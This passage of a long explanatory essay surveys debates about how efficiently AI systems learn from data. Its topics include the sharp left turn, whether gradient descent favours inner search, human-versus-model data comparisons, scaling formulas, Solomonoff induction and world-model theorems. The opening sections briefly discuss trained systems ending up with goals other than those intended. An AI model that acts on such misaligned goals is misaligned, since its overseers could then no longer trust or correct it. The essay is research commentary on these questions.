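Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect a jump like the one humans made, but it only slightly weakens step 3, which requires a learner that needs less data than the search that produced it. Small examples of such learners already exist. Pope also leaves open two other routes to very fast progress. AI systems might do AI research, or they might collect their own data, for instance by running biology experiments in rapid cycles. The second route is close to step 4.

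Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning has since brought back a little of the wastefulness that Pope described, because a long attempt receives only a pass or fail grade and is then discarded. But the training step can make every token of a successful attempt more likely, whereas natural selection cannot write an animal's memories into its genes.

Pope argued that evolution can teach AI developers little, comparing it to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. He reasoned that other manufacturers needn't worry about explosions, because they would never do that. Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that if the company had also built the world's most functional cars and come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing.

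Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed forecasts. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he tries to show that the worry about a sharp left turn doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, including its learning algorithm and its drives, such as hunger and pain. Ev tests a few groups of people in Africa, lets them go and comes back today. Human brains are basically the same, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them new training data.

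Byrnes credits three human abilities that work together: generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and accumulating the results without limit. He denies that this was a one-time release of wasted learning, because Ev would be even more astonished after another 100,000 years. In January 2025 he judged that no released AI had all three abilities to any appreciable degree, and predicted that some later system would. He thought the change would probably happen more gradually than in a single training run.

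*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* treats the two positions as compatible. Pope can be right about current training, and a system that accumulates knowledge by itself could still bring a large change. The remaining disagreement is about how large and sudden that change would be, and the history of evolution can't settle it.

### Whether gradient descent favours networks that search

Hubinger and colleagues gave a general reason to expect SGD to produce networks that search internally. Listing the right action for every situation takes a very long description. A search procedure and a short statement of the goal can produce the same behaviour from a much shorter one, so if training favours simple solutions, it should favour search.

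*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that a short program can take a great deal of computation to run. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, which for ten items takes 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. SGD, however, has to work within a network whose size developers fix in advance. The network might have 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation it uses to compare candidates can't be used to improve its direct response. The essay predicts that SGD will use the available computation for a large collection of rules of thumb.

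The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where no rule of thumb helps. It also notes that evolution had to keep its descriptions short enough to fit in a genome. If the brain searches internally, that limit may be the reason, and it doesn't apply to artificial networks.

Much of the debate that followed was about the meaning of "search". In the essay, the word refers to a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses it for any general-purpose method of solving problems. People working on a hard problem break it into parts and look for analogies, and rarely go through thousands of options. Wentworth would call this search, but it hardly fits the essay's definition. The objection about wasted computation is strong against search as the essay defines it, but weak against search in Wentworth's sense.

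The five-step argument depends on a network that learns, but learning doesn't require search in either sense. For example, a network that predicts coin tosses by Laplace's rule only has to count. So the essay could be entirely right without weakening step 3.

Its premise of a fixed budget also fits the newest models less well. A reasoning model runs its network once for every token it writes, and it may write thousands before answering. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and try another, and reinforcement learning strengthens this behavior when it leads to more right answers. SGD may well avoid search within a single run of the network and still produce a system that searches at length in the text it writes.

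### How the predictions have fared

Byrnes has been right so far that people would design the learning algorithms behind the strongest models. People wrote the transformer, the pretraining objective and the reinforcement learning procedures, and the developers credit these in their own accounts rather than a search over learning algorithms. Outer searches have mostly improved parts of systems that people had already designed, as he predicted.

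Byrnes's critics have been more accurate than he was about how far a network with fixed parameters could go. Language models now work for hours on unfamiliar problems, keeping notes and running programs. Developers retrain them and release a new version every few months. This is very close to the cycle of training and use that Shah described in 2021, and it has produced much more capable systems than Byrnes's comparison with the banana hat would suggest.

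The two men's central disagreement is unresolved, because these systems don't yet add to their own skills for years as the bicycle mechanic does. In the discussion of his 2025 review, Byrnes said he expected the training techniques then in wide use would not lead to AGI, because he didn't see how they would produce open-ended accumulation. Shah had mostly set aside whether evolution is a good analogy. He found the analogy useful for explaining how a trained system can end up with the wrong goals, and probably agreed with Byrnes that developers won't build AGI by natural selection.

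No one has settled the draft reviewer's bet on a learned update rule either. Developers still rely on SGD, which favours Byrnes by the reviewer's test. But if a search found a rule that let a language model keep learning from its daily work, search would have produced the part that Byrnes expected people to write.

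## How much data AI systems and people need to learn

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel writes that a person takes in about 200 million words while growing up, while developers train a leading AI model on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference. If the comparison is fair, today's learning methods are very far from the learner in the five-step argument.

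### Checking the comparison

Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

or roughly 270 million tokens, since an English word averages about 1.3 tokens. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong puts the training text of Llama 4 Scout, an open model, at 40 trillion tokens, which is about 150,000 times as much. For a full millionfold gap, a model would need 270 trillion tokens, within the upper part of Patel's range.

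The human figure may be too high, especially for small children. Patel's rate comes to nearly 12 million words a year, while the LessWrong essay cites recordings in which children under four heard a few million words a year from adults. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a critique of AI companies by the parent of a four-year-old, assumes 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day, which gives 105 million words by age four. The parent calls that ludicrously high and thinks the true number is 10 to 100 times smaller.

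Patel's ratio isn't a clean comparison of sample efficiency, because models and people end up with different skills. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a mediocre language model knows about far more subjects than any person, and that models as small as GPT-2 already beat people at predicting the next token. A fairer comparison would estimate how much text a model would need to match one eighteen-year-old at the things that person can do.

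Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that even with the previous 16 years of life included, this is three to four orders of magnitude less experience than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. The LessWrong essay gives 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla customers using its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, those are 7 million and 330 million hours, or about 70 and 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. Patel's estimate fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's real driving, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The companies also may not train on every mile driven.

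Patel's third example is robots. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't produced a robot that can do complex, open-ended work.

The LessWrong essay argues in response that in most of these comparisons the person has already been trained. It describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognize ladders or threats, players took over twenty minutes and explored almost at random.

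Byrnes accepts this point about the teenager, but thinks that AI also fails the fair version of the test. Nobody can give a general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if this were possible, it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Such a system wouldn't fit in a car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has over 4,000 times as many synapses, the connections between its neurons.

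### What evolution could have stored

Perhaps people need little data because evolution has already done their pretraining. The small size of the genome, which Byrnes used to argue that nearly all of a person's knowledge comes after birth, counts against this. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at two bits per letter. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each letter.) A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough guess for the leading ones, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times as much. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, so even if the genome did nothing except describe the brain, it would have one bit for every 25,000 synapses. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that genes don't vary with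 the language people speak, so evolution can't have stored English in them.

However, 750 megabytes is plenty for a learning algorithm and some useful expectations about the world, since a short rule can specify millions of connections. Patel thinks evolution mostly found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions. A built-in reward for curiosity is a plausible example. Agent57, a game-playing system that gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including several where rewards are so rare that earlier systems rarely found any.

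The LessWrong essay describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who tested how much a network gains from first training on data that contains no facts. They trained a network to predict patterns on a grid, where each pattern followed its own random rule, and then trained it on ordinary text, maths or code. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network without the grid training. It also did better than a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. This gain is tiny compared with a factor of 150,000.

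Patel has another objection to the evolution story. If pretraining is how a model catches up with evolution, the model should then learn new skills with about as little training as an educated adult. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new language, but developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, and the model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel infers this from job listings and the revenue of the companies that sell the data. Direct measurements would be strong evidence, but nobody has made them. In-context learning, which sometimes needs only a single example, also counts against Patel's objection.

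### Senses, and choosing what to learn

Children learn from what they see, hear and touch, as well as from words. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, estimated in 2024 that by age four a child's eyes have sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as a large model gets from text. The LessWrong essay redoes the calculation with measurements of animal retinas, which suggest that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits per second, instead of LeCun's 80. At that rate, a child has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age twelve, still some 15 times the information in a model's 40 trillion tokens of text.

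Patel's own estimate for all the senses is only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eyes send is repetition. Someone who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 40 billion bits by the retinal measure but learns almost nothing.

People born blind are a better test of how much data humans need than any count of bits. Byrnes recalls that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he hadn't rechecked the figure. If he is right, the other senses supply at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age twelve, around a seventh of the information in those 40 trillion tokens. Yet people born blind grow up about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Gwern and Patel make the same argument, though Gwern adds that deaf and blind people do worse at language tasks. None of the three cites a study.

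Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is doubtful, since a deaf child in a signing family is exposed to a full language through sight.

Blindness mainly reduces the amount of data a child receives. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and learns what their actions do, so the evidence from blind children casts doubt on the importance of the amount of data, but much less on the value of acting in a physical world. Gwern doubts that value too, because training on robot data has so far not made models better at other tasks, while language models have helped robots a lot.

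In theory, a learner that chooses what to learn can need much less data. Suppose you want to find a secret cut-off between 0 and 1,000, and you can learn whether a given number is above or below it. With random numbers, you need on the order of a thousand to find the cut-off to within 1. If you can choose the numbers, you can halve the range each time and need only ten. Gwern agrees that an effect like this could explain the whole gap between AI systems and people, but doubts that it does, because children will watch the same video hundreds of times and tend to explore a new game more or less at random. These are casual observations, and the repetition may be useful, since language models with little text also learn more by going over it many times.

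EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of a game and plans inside it, typically beats the human benchmark after about two hours of play, although people still beat every system of this kind on 9 of 26 games. Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours, because a computer can play millions of imagined games between two real ones. People also rehearse things in their heads, but a person imagining a game of chess isn't paying attention to anything else, so rehearsal takes time they could have spent taking in new data.

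### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models generally need less data to reach the same error. The brain is larger than any of these models if one synapse counts as one parameter, though nobody knows whether it should. The LessWrong essay compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest models, a factor of 15.

The usual formula for the effect of size comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

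L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A and B are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade size against data. At the best split, a 1% increase in N lowers the error by as much as a 1% increase in D would, which means that

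0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28

The size term and the data term are then in the ratio 28 to 34. Take units in which they are 0.28 and 0.34, so together they add 0.62 to the error. If N grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can rise to 0.62 before the model is any worse than it was. That is an increase of 0.62/0.34, or 1.82 times. Since the data term depends on D^0.28, the data can shrink by a factor of

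1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. Making a model as large as the brain would save even less data, since by this formula a model 15 times larger still needs about a quarter as much.

But the factor of 8.5 holds only for models with the best split, which leading models don't have. Developers train them on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Patel's website, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Most of the avoidable error in such a model comes from its small size. If we put 100 times the usual tokens per parameter into the formula and keep the training compute the same, growing the model without limit would cut the data it needs about 200-fold. That would still leave a factor of 700 or more to explain.

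The formula may also be wrong for this question. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that were trained on their text about once, so less text also meant less training. A learner with little text and plenty of compute could go over the text many times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and chose the best number of passes for each. In the Chinchilla formula, size and data are separate terms, so quadrupling the text should help every model equally. Xu and colleagues found that it helped large models more. They then fitted a formula in which size and data interact. When they used it to predict the results for 400 million tokens, its typical error was about a fifth of Chinchilla's.

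So Patel's ceiling isn't firm. But under the newer formula, doubling the text removes only about 8% of the avoidable error, even for an infinitely large model. Xu and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so neither formula can be safely applied to a network the size of a brain.

### Learning more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. By Patel's estimate, that is somewhat less language than an eighteen-year-old has taken in. The standard recipe of more passes and more parameters helped at first, but the models soon began to memorise the text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

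Weight decay fixed much of this. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which makes it harder for a network to retain details that appear only once or twice. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. Kim and colleagues then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of each network's individual mistakes. Xu and colleagues also trained on each passage both intact and with random tokens hidden, so that the network couldn't rely too much on any one detail.

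The table shows how many times more text the comparison method would need to do equally well.

| Method | Text used | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: one model, strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.1 |
| Kim and colleagues: five models averaged | 200 million | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues: unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues: eight models averaged, further training on maths | 4 billion | 17.5 |
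| Xu and colleagues: hidden tokens on top of strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 200–400 million | 1.3 |

The figure of 17.5 is less impressive than it looks. The models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and the comparison model, which used 73 billion tokens of maths text, kept its developers' original settings. With 4 billion tokens, training in smaller batches alone raised the average test score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the saving came from correcting a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' method made its largest gain on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the score rose only from 45% to 55%, and guessing gets 50%.

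Kim and colleagues expect their data savings to last as the amount of text grows, because the error fell at a similar rate for all their recipes up to 1.6 billion tokens. They also trained one small network on text generated by eight averaged networks. It kept 83% of the improvement, so the finished model doesn't have to need much compute to run.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest along these lines. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the entrant whose model has the lowest error on unseen text wins. On the track with almost no limit on compute, the record fell from 3.402 in late February to 3.001 in late April. If error depends on data roughly as it did for Kim and colleagues, training on about four times as much text would give the same improvement. The first entry already used strong weight decay, and the record run took about 350 times as much chip time.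 But on the track limited to one hour on eight chips, the error fell to 3.195, about half the improvement, with hardly any extra computing.

Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with far more text, up to a trillion tokens. According to the LessWrong essay, they trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then used it to produce new documents from the same collection. Adding these to the training text produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that they got from 20 times as much original text.

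The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, trains systems on an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. Entrants use at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the larger amount is the organisers' round figure for what a thirteen-year-old has encountered. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the current rules allow ten passes through the text and do not limit compute. In 2025, the system that did best on language tasks in the 10-million-word category learned by filling in hidden words, and its training procedure adjusted which words to hide during training. Ordering the text from easy to hard has brought little improvement.

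*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) mentions another track, in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. This is closer to how children learn, but the larger model may have been trained on vast amounts of text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a 2026 track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether methods tuned on English also work for other languages.

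These savings are small next to a gap of 150,000. They come from a few years of small-scale work, when developers could usually just collect more text.

### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

Gwern proposes a much more radical change to how developers train models, and calls it speculative. The proposal is based on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on simple arithmetic problems first memorises the answers and fails on new problems. If training continues long after it has learned every answer, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems, because it has switched from stored answers to a general method. Gwern suspects that language models never reach this stage and instead rely on memorised facts and shortcuts, which work well enough on most text.

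To push a model past this stage, Gwern would give it more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps over 100 trillion, and train it on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The learning rate, or step size, would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. Large steps would push the network out of solutions based on memorising, and small steps would let it settle into better ones. Gwern expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training and to remember few facts, but eventually to generalise as people do. This would also explain why people are so forgetful despite their huge brains.

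This idea remains untested. Gwern finds essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. Results from Kim and colleagues and from the Slowrun partly fit the idea, since large models with strong weight decay learned more from little text. But their errors fell smoothly, without the sudden change that Gwern predicts, and their models were thousands of times smaller.

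A full test would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for Grok 4. This assumes a model with 100 trillion parameters, a thousand passes through 100 million words, and 6 operations per parameter per token. But the steps must run in sequence, so adding chips wouldn't speed it up much, and finding the right settings could take many runs. Gwern suggests starting with small models on arithmetic. The question would be whether they improve faster than ordinary models on the hardest problems, even if they do worse on average.

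### Whether progress has come mainly from better data

Patel suspects that models have hardly become better at learning from each example in recent years, and that developers have mostly given them more and better examples. Beren Millidge had argued something similar in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks much of this algorithmic progress is better data. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes to training data that is much closer to the tasks people test models on. Millidge was relying on experience in the field, and suggested testing the claim directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with fixed compute.

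*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a test of this kind, with designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These savings overlap a good deal, although the article describes them as mostly independent. Independent savings would multiply to 44-fold, but the combined saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The share of the saving attributed to designs therefore depends on whether you add them before or after the better data.

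The largest of these runs was also about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that help more as compute grows, and small runs would not show much of that benefit. The article on Patel's website concedes that the main benefit of better designs may have been to make huge runs possible, and that large models may depend less on careful filtering. Part of the dispute is about terminology. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better algorithms and better data together as software progress, and calls the usual term "a bit of a misnomer".

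Methods that save compute do not necessarily save data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that new image recognition methods had mostly let researchers reach the same performance with less compute, not with fewer images. If language models have followed the same pattern, years of fast progress may have done little for sample efficiency. Better data can make each token more useful, but developers now get much of the best data by paying experts to write questions, answers and worked reasoning. Millidge saw this effort as a sign that the models still lacked the core of learning that an AGI must have, and shifted towards expecting AGI later.

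## How little data could be enough in principle

The data savings researchers have found so far don't show how large such savings could be, and people may not be close to the limit either. But even a perfect learner would have limits, and some follow from simple counting.

### Counting hypotheses

Since one bit halves the number of possibilities, identifying one of 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses takes at least k bits. A lucky answer to a yes-or-no question may rule out far more than half of them, but no question can rule out more than half on average.

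By this measure, data is plentiful. A gigabyte of text holds 8 billion bits, enough in principle to pick out one hypothesis from a set so large that its size is a number 2.4 billion digits long. A physics textbook of a million characters takes up a thousandth of that gigabyte.

The number of raw bits in a dataset overstates how much a learner can use, since a second copy of a file adds nothing and a gigabyte of recipes contains almost no information about the orbit of Mars. A learner usually runs out of compute before it runs out of useful data. The chips at New Carlisle can do about 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If testing a hypothesis took a single operation, they would need 57 years to test 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and about 7 × 10³¹ years to test 2²⁰⁰, which is the most that 200 bits, or 25 characters of text, could distinguish. So a learner can't test every hypothesis in turn, and has to improve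 one step by step, as SGD does, or build new ones from parts it already has.

### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how well a learner could predict with unlimited compute. His method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data comes from. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Whenever a new bit arrives, the method discards every program that predicted it wrongly, and the remaining programs predict the next bit by a weighted vote.

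Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data. This program is never wrong, so it keeps its weight of 2^−K forever. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. If the method gave the actual next bit a probability of p, the weight of the programs that remain is at most p times what it was. That weight can never fall below 2^−K, so for any amount of data

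−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₃ − … ≤ K

Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, it uses up more than one bit of this total, so this must happen fewer than K times. Solomonoff also proved a version for data that involves chance. In that version, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, and the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones add up, on average, to at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K.

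For example, if a program of 10,000 bits (1,250 characters) produces the data, the method will make fewer than 10,000 bad guesses in total. One uncompressed colour picture from a one-megapixel webcam has 24 million bits. But besides the laws of physics, a program that reproduces a webcam's pictures has to specify where the camera is and what is in front of it, which could make K very large.

K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between them, which is usually short. But somebody could invent a language in which general relativity is a single command, which would amount to giving the learner the answer.

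No computer can run the method. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of these. A program that has printed nothing for a year might print the right bit tomorrow, so the vote is never final. A computer could instead run only programs of up to L bits for at most T steps each, but that takes on the order of 2^L × T steps, and each extra bit of length doubles that number.

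### An alien message and a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is about how much careful thinkers could infer from very little data. In the story's world, potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. One night, stars start to change brightness, one every second. Each star either brightens or dims, so each change conveys one bit. The changes stop after a month and a half, for a total of about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. The next batch comes ten years later.

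People notice that the bits form groups of 32 and that the pattern almost repeats every 512 groups, so they arrange the groups in a grid. Physicists begin to suspect that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that fit only the data they were made for, they show gifted students the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. The second grid shows that some objects have moved, and the third shows how their motion changes. By the fifth, the physicists can use the two megabytes they have already received to predict almost exactly what will arrive.

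The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein didn't come close to using data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. The story can't be evidence for this, because Yudkowsky decided which theories would turn out right. But it clearly shows that data and thinking are separate resources. In the story, a whole civilisation spends ten years thinking about each half-megabyte, and a machine that thinks much faster than people could also put a lot of thought into a little data.

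In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a physicist who blogs as titotal checked what could be learned from the apple. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With no other forces, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of this distance because of an error in dividing by the mass.) The force of a gentle breeze is billions of times greater than the attraction between the apples.

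In a video, apples fall straight down and show no sign of attracting each other. The simplest explanation is a constant downward pull, or a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. Under his law, gravity also weakens with the square of the distance, but over a one-metre fall the Earth's pull changes by only three parts in ten million. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, but only with a very sensitive balance shielded from draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still, and one of the main clues was a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. And titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that included neither theory.

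These objections defeat the claim that a few frames could make general relativity probable. Yudkowsky makes the weaker claim that the machine would consider the theory, but a machine that lists mathematically simple laws could do that before seeing any frames. It needs data to rank the laws, and webcam footage of an apple is the wrong kind of data. Readers also disagree about how to rank the laws before any data arrives. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, one argued that quantum theory more or less forces weak gravity to look like general relativity, and another replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write.

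### Where a fast learner gets its speed

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, grants for the sake of argument that three frames of an apple contain enough information, but doubts that any mind could extract the theory from them. Data can fully determine an answer that nobody can compute. For instance, a map of 200 cities determines the shortest route through all of them, but there are about 10³⁷² routes to compare.

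According to the essay, intelligent systems get around this mostly by reusing abstractions, meaning concepts and methods they have already worked out. A child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the table for single digits, and then uses the table to multiply long numbers. Each stage makes the next one quick. The essay concludes that a superintelligence that starts out with no knowledge is impossible. An engineer could build in helpful expectations, but those are knowledge too, and they have to come from somewhere.

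The route example is weaker than it looks, because existing programs don't compare every route. They can find the exact shortest route through a few hundred cities in seconds, and for millions of cities they can find a route within a few per cent of the shortest. But those programs rely on decades of mathematics, which fits the essay's view of where speed comes from.

The essay also concludes that training an AI must always be slow and take a lot of data. This is less convincing, since the essay never defines "slow". In the comments, its author admitted being surprised by how small the human genome is, and said that learning systems might be able to be smaller than the essay had assumed.

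The five-step argument is compatible with most of this, because the outer search gives its learner initial knowledge, as evolution did for people through the genome and the machinery of the cell.

### Laws and particular facts

Some facts can't be worked out from the available data, however fast one thinks. The essay's example is a person with three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could tell from this whether the third is male or female. A family photograph might settle it, but only by supplying the missing information.

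General laws are different because many observations bear on each one. Falling stones, tides and planets all provide evidence about gravity, so a learner that lacks one kind of evidence can often use another. Knowing a law also reduces the data needed for later predictions. Someone who knows the law of gravity and the mass of the Sun can predict a new planet's orbit quite well from only six more numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity.

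Learning the names of a million cities hardly helps you predict the name of the next one. A geographer might work out that there should be a port at the mouth of a certain river, but not what people call it. A random eight-letter name takes 38 bits to specify. Real names follow patterns that reduce this number, but reasoning can't bring it to zero. The same is true of many social conventions.

Such contingent facts take little data. A million of them at 38 bits each would fit in five megabytes. The hard part is getting them, since each fact has to come from a map, a resident or some other source that records it. Some facts can be recovered indirectly. Nobody wrote down when a prehistoric volcano erupted, but a geologist who knows how fast certain atoms decay can date the eruption from a piece of rock. A better learner can therefore save a lot of data on laws and on facts that leave traces,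 but very little on arbitrary facts.

### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

In step 4 of the argument, the learner builds its own model of how the world behaves. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, even if nobody designed it to.

Their theorem is about a simplified world with a finite number of states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can give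 the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof extracts the estimate from either-or goals. For example, suppose a button lights a lamp with some unknown probability. With its first move, the agent has to bet on whether 100 presses will light the lamp at most r times or more than r times. If the true probability is 30%, a perfect agent bets on "more than r" while r is below 30 and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30. An observer who raises r one step at a time can estimate the probability from the value at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late.

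For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. So the agent can do well without knowing much about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need such a model, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely.

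The method was tested on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

The proof depends heavily on its condition about goals. An agent that bets well on how often a lamp will light must have information about how often it lights, so these goals come close to testing for a world model directly. A very useful AI system can still fail such a test. The proof also doesn't cover worlds where part of the state is hidden, as it is in nearly all real work. And it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

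Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Their theorem doesn't give the amount of data that takes, or where the data must come from. Estimating a probability near one half to within about a percentage point takes around 2,500 trials. Their test world has 100 combinations of state and action, so a learner that treats each one separately would need roughly 250,000 trials. If one simple law governed all the combinations, every trial would be evidence about all of them, and a few thousand might be enough. The theorem applies to both learners, and to one that got its model from books. It supports the claim that a general agent has a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent can build one from a little experience of its own.

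### General relativity from the books of 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of what a machine can infer beyond its data. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that passed "would be AGI".

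The test lets the system read everything written up to 1911, so it doesn't require learning from little data. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces, and astronomers knew about Mercury's orbit. A success would show that a system can reach a new theory from the human record, but not that it could do so without that record.

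In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are structurally unable to pass this test. They can generalise from many cases and derive the consequences of given premises, but Einstein had too few observations to generalise from and no premises from which to derive general relativity, so he had to jump to a new explanation. This is a good argument against learning from statistical frequency alone, but a weaker one against a search for short theories, because such a search can favour one theory over another even with little data. Nobody knows, though, whether it would have ranked general relativity above a small correction to Newton's law.

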